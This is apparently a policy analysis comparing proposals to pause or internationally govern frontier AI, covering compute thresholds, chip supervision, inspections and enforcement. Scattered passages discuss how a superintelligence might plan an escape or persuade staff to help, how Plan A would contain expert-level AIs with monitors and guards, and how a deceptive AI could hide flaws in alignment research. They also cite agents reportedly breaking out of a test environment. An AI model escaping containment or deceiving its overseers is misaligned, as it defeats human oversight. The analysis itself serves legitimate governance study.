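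Drills like this would be cheap, and they would show whether officials could reach the right people and how long a shutdown took. But they would not cover cases where someone had stolen the model or it had copied itself to other machines, because calling the developer would not be enough to shut it down.

### The order of the steps

The three papers give a rough sequence. One leading country, probably the United States or Britain, caps training computation at home and builds its own shutdown system. It then drafts a treaty and invites other governments to sign. Once the treaty is in force, the members negotiate the agency and set up MAGIC, which starts with narrow systems and gradually moves to powerful general ones. The moratorium ends only if the agency gets enough evidence.

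In *Taking control*, Miotti allowed six months from the British summit for a second summit to consider the treaty, and a year for most of the major AI powers to sign. Governments did meet again, in Seoul in May 2024, but the meeting produced voluntary commitments from AI companies and no treaty. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes similar institutions, including a joint project among US allies, and thinks building them may take years or decades.

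Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address the political feasibility of a moratorium or the laws needed to enforce one. They suggest that national moratoria could come first and provide the basis for a treaty, but they do not explain why a government would accept the disadvantages of a moratorium before its rivals did. Miotti's *Taking control* covers only the later stage, when members could use sanctions and chip export restrictions to bring in countries that stayed out.

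The laboratory's opening date is also unclear. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the monopoly and the moratorium as simultaneous, but under the treaty the moratorium begins while the agency is still to be negotiated, so the halt might run for years with no joint laboratory. The papers also do not specify who pays for MAGIC, how members vote, or who decides that a design has been "proven safe". If MAGIC's own researchers decide, they will be judging whether their work may continue.

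The largest gap is that the treaty contains no exemption for MAGIC. Its members promise to prohibit all systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. The agency may research powerful AI, but no clause explicitly allows it to train models above the limit, and the limit can be lifted only after the agency has evidence that it can build such systems safely. MAGIC would start with models at the level of GPT-4, already well over the limit, so it would need an extra clause before it could begin its first experiments.

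### Why exempt anyone?

Leaving the exemption out may have been wise. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory doesn't either, and an AI that escaped from MAGIC would be as dangerous as one that escaped from OpenAI. In March 2023, before the MAGIC proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for a ceiling on training computation with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". Scher and colleagues' argument for a worldwide halt supports his position, since it does not depend on who builds the system.

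MAGIC's exemption looks hard to justify wherever governments set the limit. If crossing the limit is clearly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if it might be disastrous, MAGIC should not cross it either. The exemption is also a political problem, because people who might accept a universal ban on something that could kill everyone will find it harder to accept an exception for one favoured group.

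This argument assumes a model is equally dangerous wherever it is. But a limit that applies to everyone needs a wide safety margin, because thousands of companies might modify a model, connect it to the internet or publish its weights. A few vetted scientists could study the same model on an isolated computer with much less risk. GPT-4 was far above the proposed limit, and millions of people used it without catastrophe. So there is probably a range of models that a joint laboratory could study safely, even though a universal ban should cover them. Beyond that range the argument still holds, and nobody knows exactly where the range ends.

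Supporters of MAGIC can reply that it would face no competitive pressure. Miotti argued in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, an article for *Time*, that this would allow the laboratory to ensure adequate safety. He is right that competition gives companies a reason to skip tests and ignore bad results. Removing it would make people more willing to use a known safety method, but it would not supply a method that nobody has discovered.

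The race would also have to actually be over. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists less racing and more time to manage misalignment among the possible advantages of a monopoly in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The group leans towards a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, partly because this seems more feasible than a UN-led project. But it concedes that such a coalition is less likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. A laboratory without China might end the race between American companies but not the race between countries.

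A better reply is that MAGIC could move more slowly, spending years on one generation of models. By contrast, a speaker arguing for a treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* says that a plan for American companies to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. More importantly, MAGIC is supposed to stop when it cannot prove a design safe. If its managers followed this rule strictly, they would never knowingly build the system that the objection is about.

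They might then build very little. Experts do not know how to demonstrate safety, so MAGIC could remain at its starting point for a decade or more while its members funded it and waited for the promised benefits. Governments would be tempted to accept less than proof. The slower pace therefore answers the objection only if the laboratory is willing to go a long time without success.

Miotti compared MAGIC to the laboratories that handle lethal pathogens, where governments allow a few specialists to do work they forbid to everyone else. Guards and isolated computers would help prevent theft and accidental leaks, either of which could put a dangerous model in the hands of someone reckless. They would be less effective against a superintelligence, which, unlike a virus, might plan its escape or persuade a technician to help it. Its keepers would also have to let some information out for it to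 be of any use. International membership could help or hurt security. Forethought thinks government involvement could improve information security, while having more actors involved could make it harder.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, accepts part of the objection. Under its proposal, countries might permit very high-risk AI only inside a joint laboratory, and prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. The laboratory could study models too risky for companies, but would not be allowed to try to build superintelligence. This exemption is more defensible than MAGIC's, although someone would still have to judge a model's risk category before it was built.

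### From MAGIC to A Narrow Path

A year later, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* kept much of the 2023 design, including limits based on computation, the burden of proof on developers, emergency shutdowns and, in GUARD, an international research body. The biggest change was to the laboratory's role. The 2023 plan centred on MAGIC, and its moratorium existed largely to protect MAGIC's monopoly. *A Narrow Path* put the prohibitions first and left the lasting institutions mostly to the next phase. Its bans on AIs that improve other AIs and on systems able to escape would apply to models of any size. This partly closes a gap in the MAGIC plan, which would have left small autonomous agents alone.

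The goal also became more cautious. Miotti's treaty allowed for the possibility that the agency could one day build superintelligence safely, whereas *A Narrow Path* does not include it even in its last phase. In another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti argues for a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans.

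Others have proposed multinational laboratories for a nearly opposite purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a plan for "bridge powers", countries outside the American and Chinese blocs, to develop advanced AI together before they become too dependent on either. In August 2026, researchers writing for Uppsala University recommended that Sweden and other mid-sized economies pool their resources to build frontier models. They too hope that a partnership would make AI safer and more trustworthy. But their partnership would add another developer at the frontier, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be the only one.

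## MIRI's agreement and Aguirre's compute limits

Neither MIRI's draft agreement nor Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* begins with a joint laboratory or sets an end date for the halt. Both rely on counting computation, but they would forbid very different amounts of it. MIRI's technical governance team published its draft in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would stop most progress in general-purpose AI and put nearly all the world's AI chips under supervision. Aguirre's essay was published eight months earlier. In his example, the halt begins when the US government asks companies not to start training runs larger than any they have already completed.

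### A coalition led by two rivals

Scher and colleagues built the agreement around the United States and China because they don't think either could achieve much alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but ignored everyone else, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. Members would therefore promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop the development of superintelligence in countries that haven't joined.

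The two governments would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit others later. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, supervise training and propose changes to the limits. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, its Director-General could change a limit immediately, which is much faster than waiting for the yearly meeting in Miotti's treaty. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council's members would pay the budget, while the MAGIC papers left open who would pay.

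Countries without a Council seat would have less say, because the Council could amend the agreement by its own consensus. France or India, for example, might have to follow rules it had no vote on. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement with fewer decision-makers is easier to adapt, and they expect other powers to bargain for seats. The main incentive to join is access to AI chips, which members could own and make under supervision but would normally refuse to sell to non-members.

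Taiwan needs a special arrangement because its status is disputed and its company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What the limits allow

The draft agreement would let anyone train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. It would require approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban post-training (further training of a model after its initial training) above 10²³ FLOP. Any new training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training.

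This separate limit covers existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Nobody can take back published weights, so the draft lets people keep using old models but limits how much they can improve them. Under the draft, GPT-4 could have stayed in service, whereas Miotti's treaty would have required OpenAI to withdraw it.

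Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict this confidently before training, so they limit training computation instead. They set the threshold slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, to leave room for better algorithms. They also closed a loophole in Miotti's treaty, which counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would use the higher of two counts, the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used.

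Suppose a university laboratory has 24 H100s and wants to train a model with 5×10²² FLOP, which would take about three and a half weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The laboratory must first submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and approve the run in writing. They may not take away data or storage devices. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

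Either country's inspectors could refuse approval, and the draft doesn't list the grounds for refusal. A Chinese official could stop a training run at an American university, and the Americans could complain only to a Council on which China has a veto. The technical body could reduce the burden by presuming approval for safe kinds of work, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and could exempt some of this work from the 10²⁴ ban. For general-purpose models, though, the two governments would need to trust each other not to use refusals for commercial advantage.

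### Finding and supervising the chips

The agreement covers any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares this to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape supervision could therefore evade the approval process, but training a banned model would be impractical.

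Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips again, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

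Scher and colleagues give a different timetable in an appendix, where governments find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but take two years to find the rest. The slower schedule is more believable. They think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find, and that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Missing some small clusters for a while would matter less than the contradiction between the timetables suggests, because relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips.

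Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun the owners' declared work. They would switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. Owners could still run existing AI models. This can be done with much slower connections between chips than training requires, so inspectors might prevent training by requiring slower cables.

Slower cables wouldn't stop an existing model from doing forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much this way. A year later, by Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Inspectors would now have a stronger reason to look at what models were working on, which is more intrusive than checking whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and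 colleagues foresaw this difficulty and gave it as a reason not to delay.

### Who decides which research to forbid

Scher and colleagues worry that sudden jumps in algorithms, as well as steady yearly improvement, could undermine a limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. Researchers might also succeed with a completely different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips.

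The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work researchers could continue under supervision and which they must stop. The restrictions would not cover research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, unless it also advanced general capabilities.

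Each country would penalise its own offenders. American and Chinese officials would also interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their jobs and place auditors in some high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. They also propose incentives, citing a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. But some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million, so officials would have to choose carefully whom to watch.

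One reader of the draft, who welcomed a serious attempt to ban research towards AGI, summarised this part as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and forbids it. The reader expected the committee to face heavy pressure to relax the rules, and thought it could easily pretend its boundary was good when it wasn't. As alternatives, the reader suggested making researchers declare a specific task, or banning any system that still worked well when other people copied it into a different field.

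The transformer shows how hard it is to write such a rule. Its inventors introduced it in 2017 to translate between languages, so it could have passed a test based on the declared task. A test based on copying would have caught it only after other researchers had tried it elsewhere and learned how useful it was. MIRI told the reader that the team did not have good answers about the details and that one member would probably spend a couple of months on them.

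A committee might still be able to do this, and Scher and colleagues compare it to the US agency that decides which nuclear information is secret. But governments controlled most nuclear research from early on, whereas thousands of people in private companies and universities already know how to improve AI. The legal position is uncertain too. American law treats some nuclear information as secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, and the courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech.

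The other objection is that the system would be oppressive. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse centralised chips and the monitoring of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an obedient superintelligence would give great power to the few people in charge of it. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

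This is a reasonable defence of accepting some new powers, but it is less reassuring about who would hold them. Narrow legal powers protect researchers only if courts can enforce their limits against the government, which Chinese courts cannot reliably do. The draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum abroad, but it doesn't extend this protection to scientists whom the authorities wrongly accuse of banned research, who might also need it.

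### Acting against violators

Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, the agreement would authorise "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A country that attacked would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

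Scher and colleagues spell this out so that potential violators know what to expect. They cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to past alliances between former enemies facing an urgent shared threat.

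The threat is most credible against weaker countries. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but it is hard to imagine China keeping this promise after an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the United States keeping it after a Chinese strike on an American one.

The voting rules could make such a crisis worse. If the United States suspected China of hiding a data centre, it could request a short-notice inspection, but this would require consensus on the Council, so China could block it. A strike would need no prior approval and the Council would review it only afterwards, so the agreement makes it easier to bomb a suspected site than to inspect one. Excluding the suspected country from the vote could fix this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the agreement models these inspections, already does so.

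A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterward. For the United States or China, this would mean giving up the physical basis of its AI industry, so a government that had decided to leave would probably ignore the procedure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a stronger option, in which the two countries install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.

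### Stages without dates

Scher and colleagues admit that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to any of these measures. They also concede that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, sacrifice the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that further advances in AI could make it less effective.

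They describe six stages by which governments might get there, calling them a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". In the first, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on things like power grids and hospitals, and both countries begin tracking chips. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The agreement takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then, if that succeeds, building it safely.

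None of the stages has a date, and the training limits begin only in the fourth. Companies could keep building more powerful systems throughout the first three, although the authors warn that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce. The early stages are easier to start because they require little, but they would prepare for a halt without slowing anyone down.

MIRI answers the objection about political will by noting that governments often lack the will to adopt a policy until they suddenly gain it. An alarming near miss or strong public support might change their minds. Some policies do gain support this way, but that gives no reason to expect governments to change their minds before superintelligence is developed.

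### Building the off switch first

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that MIRI's team published six months before the draft agreement, distinguishes the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do so. It calls this ability an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to halt development on demand. People who disagree about whether a halt is necessary might still agree that humanity should be able to order one. The monitoring needed for an off switch could also help governments concerned about terrorism or international instability.

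*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines the technical measures that would make such a halt possible. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "off switch" was an imperfect name because building one would not mean shutting down all AI development. He also said there was no political will to restrict the most powerful systems.

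MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda describes how the sequence might work. Governments would build the off switch, and a serious AI accident would persuade them to use it for a short pause. The United States might pause alone if it were confident that other countries' systems were not yet dangerous, but an international pause would probably be safer. Governments would then use the pause to arrange a long moratorium. MIRI adds that governments might have to act before any accident, because a catastrophe may come without warning.

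This is easier to win support for than an immediate halt, but it brings back the danger of waiting. If AI systems could automate AI research before the switch was ready, the switch would have to control their use as well as their training. MIRI proposes starting early because the infrastructure could take years to build. The research agenda also concedes that the approach is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

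An off switch could also make governments complacent. Once they had one, they might let companies continue for longer, confident that they could stop them in time. To do that, they would have to recognise the last safe moment, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous.

### Aguirre's caps and the rules beneath them

In *Chapter 8* of the online edition of his essay, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes developments that governments must prohibit from those they must manage. He would prohibit runaway progress to superintelligence by limiting models to 10²⁷ FLOP of computation in training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. The speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s and is meant to stop AI from operating too fast for people to control.

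Aguirre counts computation more broadly than most developers do. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the large one. The total for any answer includes all the computation that could have affected it. By this definition, a million customers talking separately to the same model would not count as one system for the speed cap, but a million agents exchanging messages might.

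He admits that caps this high probably would not prevent AGI powerful enough to cause severe disruption. For systems below the caps, he relies on liability and licences. A developer whose AI combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer had been careful. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence, including criminal penalties in the worst cases.

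Courts could start applying such rules before a regulator existed, which is useful because the European Union took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act into effect. But a lawsuit after a catastrophe would be too late, and Aguirre agrees that liability cannot replace regulation. Under his licensing system, a company would need approval of its safety plan before training a full AGI, and before deploying it would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. If regulators applied this standard strictly, they might block AGI even without a ban.

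His example of how to introduce the caps has four steps:

1. The US government, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The government urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
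2. Within about a year, American regulators require companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, half the amount used for GPT-4. Chipmakers add controls so that a cluster equivalent to about 1,000 H100s needs regular permission to keep working.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency similar to the IAEA. Members restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stay out.
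4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, and the limits it agrees with the members become law in each country. The agency can lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if it judges this safe.

The controls in the second step resemble the features that let owners lock stolen phones remotely. Each chip could prove its identity with a secret digital key and stop working when its permission expired. Its response time could also show roughly where it was, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A chip that answered a message within two milliseconds could be no more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

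Aguirre thinks that existing chips already have the hardware for a first version of this system. Scher and colleagues are less confident that current chips would withstand tampering by a government, and expect that secure controls would take another two to five years to develop. This is largely why they want inspectors on site, while Aguirre would rely on remote reports.

He also acknowledges that faster chips would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, that better algorithms could make the caps irrelevant, and that people would object to the surveillance. He says the plan lacks political and social will, which he expects to come either from an intense effort to educate the public or from a serious AI disaster. He would also support *A Narrow Path*, but thinks its more centralised approach needs even more political will than his own.

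### The first year

The table compares the first year under each plan, starting when MIRI's agreement takes effect and when the US government makes Aguirre's request.

| Demand | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that must act | The United States, China and all other members | The United States, while it urges others to follow |
| Training to stop | Everything above 10²⁴ FLOP, and post-training above 10²³ | Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, at the government's request |
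| Training to report | Everything above 10²² FLOP, with approval from both countries' inspectors | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, in a US register |
| Chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities within 120 days | New controls, with regular permission for clusters of about 1,000 H100s |
| Research | Bans on some work, with interviews and auditors | No general restriction |

MIRI's first year is far more demanding than Aguirre's, but it begins only after the hardest negotiations are over. If both plans started tomorrow, Aguirre's would be more demanding at first. It would require American companies to give up their largest planned training runs, while MIRI's scenario would require a joint declaration, some tracking of chips and limited sharing of information.

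Aguirre's first step is therefore the quicker way to impose restraints. A president could take it without the agreement of Congress or China, although the next president could cancel it just as easily. Its reach abroad may also be limited, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan and a Chinese company using them might fall outside the request. His second step would also be useful to MIRI, since a register of large training runs, together with chips that need permission to operate, would provide much of an off switch.

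## The AI Futures Project's Plan A

Like MIRI's agreement, Plan A would put nearly all the world's AI chips under inspection, but governments would then let companies use them to train steadily more capable systems. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on the details. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

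The story is a recommendation. Its authors, who include Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, don't expect governments to follow it. They predict only what would happen if governments did. The AI Futures Project announced it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' late-July interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. They have kept revising the text, with corrections as late as September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). Kokotajlo explained in a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate.

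The AI Futures Project wrote a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny". The test would probably have revealed that Miotti's treaty lacks an exemption for MAGIC.

*AI 2040* tests whether the deal could survive a scheming China much more seriously than whether an American government would propose it, though. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. Alexander, a blogger, co-wrote the group's earlier scenario and contributed some of the writing to this one, but he is not listed as an author.

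### How the deal comes about

In the story, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026. AI agents still need programmers to manage them, but AI companies grow richer, and AI begins to affect the job market and becomes the main issue in the 2028 election. Several shocks from new models convince the US government that the situation is getting out of control.

The new president has several options. Under Plan D, for "default", the government lets the companies race. Under Plan C, it uses up a lead of a few months over China on modest safety rules. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to make the lead last longer. Plan S, for "shut it all down", stops development altogether. Under Plan A, the United States lets China check that Americans are obeying the rules. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the group's short stories about Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States refuses such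 checks.

China agrees partly because it shares some of the American fears and partly because it is losing and prefers an enforced tie to second place. The second motive seems believable, but it depends on a clear American lead. *A short summary of AI 2040*, by a reader of the plan, points out that a deal would be harder to reach if the United States fell back.

Neither country trusts the other, so Plan A is designed to protect each side even if the other cheats as much as it can. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Plan A assumes the governments will miss a small share of the chips, which Alexander puts at 1.5%. He thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so work on it would have to start well before the president made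 an offer.

### From the pause to 2040

Once both countries have declared their chips, they stop all new training runs for about a year. Companies can keep running the models they already have, and inspectors check that the data centres do nothing else. After long negotiations, the existing AI companies resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount.

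In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling at what Plan A calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts. The AI Futures Project chose this level because it thinks people could still control such systems without being sure of their goals. As Alexander describes it, the data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Guards search everyone who leaves. AIs from other companies and countries watch what each model does and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams constantly try to break these defences, which would not be enough to contain a superintelligence.

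It might not hold these systems either. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, when AI was well short of this level. The data centres in Plan A would have much stricter security, but they would also have to contain much more capable systems, at dozens of companies, for years. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a response by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, doubted that millions of AIs as good as top experts could work for so long without producing superintelligence. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that, on the scenario's default path, getting from this level to superintelligence would take only two months, and inspectors would have to prevent that step for years.

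Meanwhile, yearly economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The government supports the rest with a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Growth this fast could start another arms race. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in a decade. The countries therefore limit growth to 100% a year and confine the fastest-growing industries to zones that everyone can inspect.

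These numbers are extremely speculative, but they matter to the plan's appeal. Alexander argues that people who want rapid progress should accept the slowdown because it would still bring faster growth than most of them expect.

The main purpose of the long stop is to solve alignment. Researchers first try to make the expert-level AIs honest and cooperative, then have vast numbers of them develop alignment methods that could be trusted to work on smarter AIs. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion reliable AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed. Much depends on whether the AIs are reliable, because a deceptive one could produce alignment research with a hidden flaw, and the people checking it might not be clever enough to notice.

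By about 2040 in the story, the researchers are satisfied, and governments give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. This includes final control over nuclear weapons, so an AI could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. Elected and party leaders continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is only for the narrative. He would wait until 2100 if the AIs reported that they needed that long to be sure.

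### Open research and many companies

The plan's most unusual rule requires AI companies to publish all their research, including their model designs, training methods, alignment techniques and what happens in their research data centres. Conversations with customers stay private.

Kokotajlo worries that a few companies could otherwise decide in secret what values to give AIs that run much of the economy. He compares the published details to the ingredients on a food label. Safety researchers could study every leading model, and a government could see if a foreign company was doing something dangerous. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and a government that disliked what it saw abroad could ask for a ban.

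Publication also lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, since none can keep a better method to itself. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to end the race by leaving only one laboratory in it, whereas Plan A is meant to reduce the reward for winning. A company would have to share any discovery it paid for with every competitor, which should slow research, as intended. *A short summary of AI 2040* notes the drawback that companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research.

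One objection to publishing research is that it helps whoever breaks the deal. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, points out that companies would publish even the methods that governments had judged too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt them all at once. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement added that the policy conflicts with cybersecurity and could not be reversed, because nobody can make published research secret again.

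Plan A partly addresses this by keeping the weights of the leading models private. If anyone could download an expert-level model, a secret project could use it to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could remove its safeguards and ask it to design a pathogen. Plan A also predicts that a project running on a small number of smuggled chips would fall behind the open projects, even with the same methods. It doesn't treat the risk of a secret project as a reason to prefer the present situation, because companies already pursue advanced AI in secret.

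This is a fairly good answer as long as the defector has few chips. It fails if a government takes over the large data centres on its own side and uses the banned methods there. To guard against that, Plan A relies on the ability to destroy the data centres.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Companies would keep buying chips throughout the slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal then broke down, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing capacity as before. Plan A therefore calls for a collapse of the deal to trigger the destruction of everything built since the deal began.

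They would do this mainly by building new data centres within easy reach of their rival, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The host countries would receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The chips could also require regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working, much as Aguirre's would require permission from a regulator. The AI Futures Project hopes the destruction would be bloodless, because neither country would have to attack the other's territory.

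Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. Each country would store about as much computing capacity as it had before the deal, out of its rival's reach, so if the deal broke down, both would return to about where they started.

Davidson, who is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, compares the extra chips to dry tinder piled up in a city trying to keep out a fire. Using the authors' supplements, he calculates that the world's computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

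At that speed, noticing or responding to a violation a few days late could be fatal. A defector with millions of expert-level AIs might use them to find holes in the monitoring, and it could send troops to defend its data centres before it defected.

Davidson's biggest doubt is whether the other country would really carry out the threat. Under the nuclear doctrine, neither side attacks because it expects retaliation. The same logic would deter China from destroying the chips in America's data centres, since China would lose its own, but Plan A needs China to destroy them if America defects. To stop America from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robot industry, and lose its own. By then, these industries might make up most of the physical economy.

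The aftermath would favour the United States. By Davidson's figures, China would have more than half as much computing capacity as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after the destruction, because that was the ratio before the deal. China would therefore have good reason to hesitate, and an American government thinking of cheating would know this. So the arrangement seems to deter China better than it deters the United States, which the story assumes will behave well.

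Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but it would let AIs start an attack on their own while people are still trying to find out whether AIs can be trusted. In the story, governments don't give AIs that kind of authority until about 2040. A false alarm could also wreck the world economy.

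The threat would do little at the beginning in any case, because it applies mainly to data centres that nobody has built yet.

Davidson leans towards starting with the reverse of Plan A, in which governments would ban new chips and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better methods. This would leave less computing capacity to fuel a sudden surge in AI progress. If it turned out badly, governments could still allow more chips, whereas it would be very hard to persuade anyone to demolish trillions of dollars' worth of data centres. The drawback is that the resulting models might be less safe. With more computing capacity, companies can get better results from large models that reason in text people can follow. More efficient methods might lead to models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. *Additional research for Plan A* welcomes variants of the plan and says that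 limiting computing capacity would be easier to enforce than its own version.

### Why not stop for longer?

The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S, a complete halt, would be much better than racing. Its preferred version of Plan S would freeze capabilities for at least three to five years and then let them rise more slowly than in Plan A. The project prefers Plan A mainly because it doesn't expect any deal to last.

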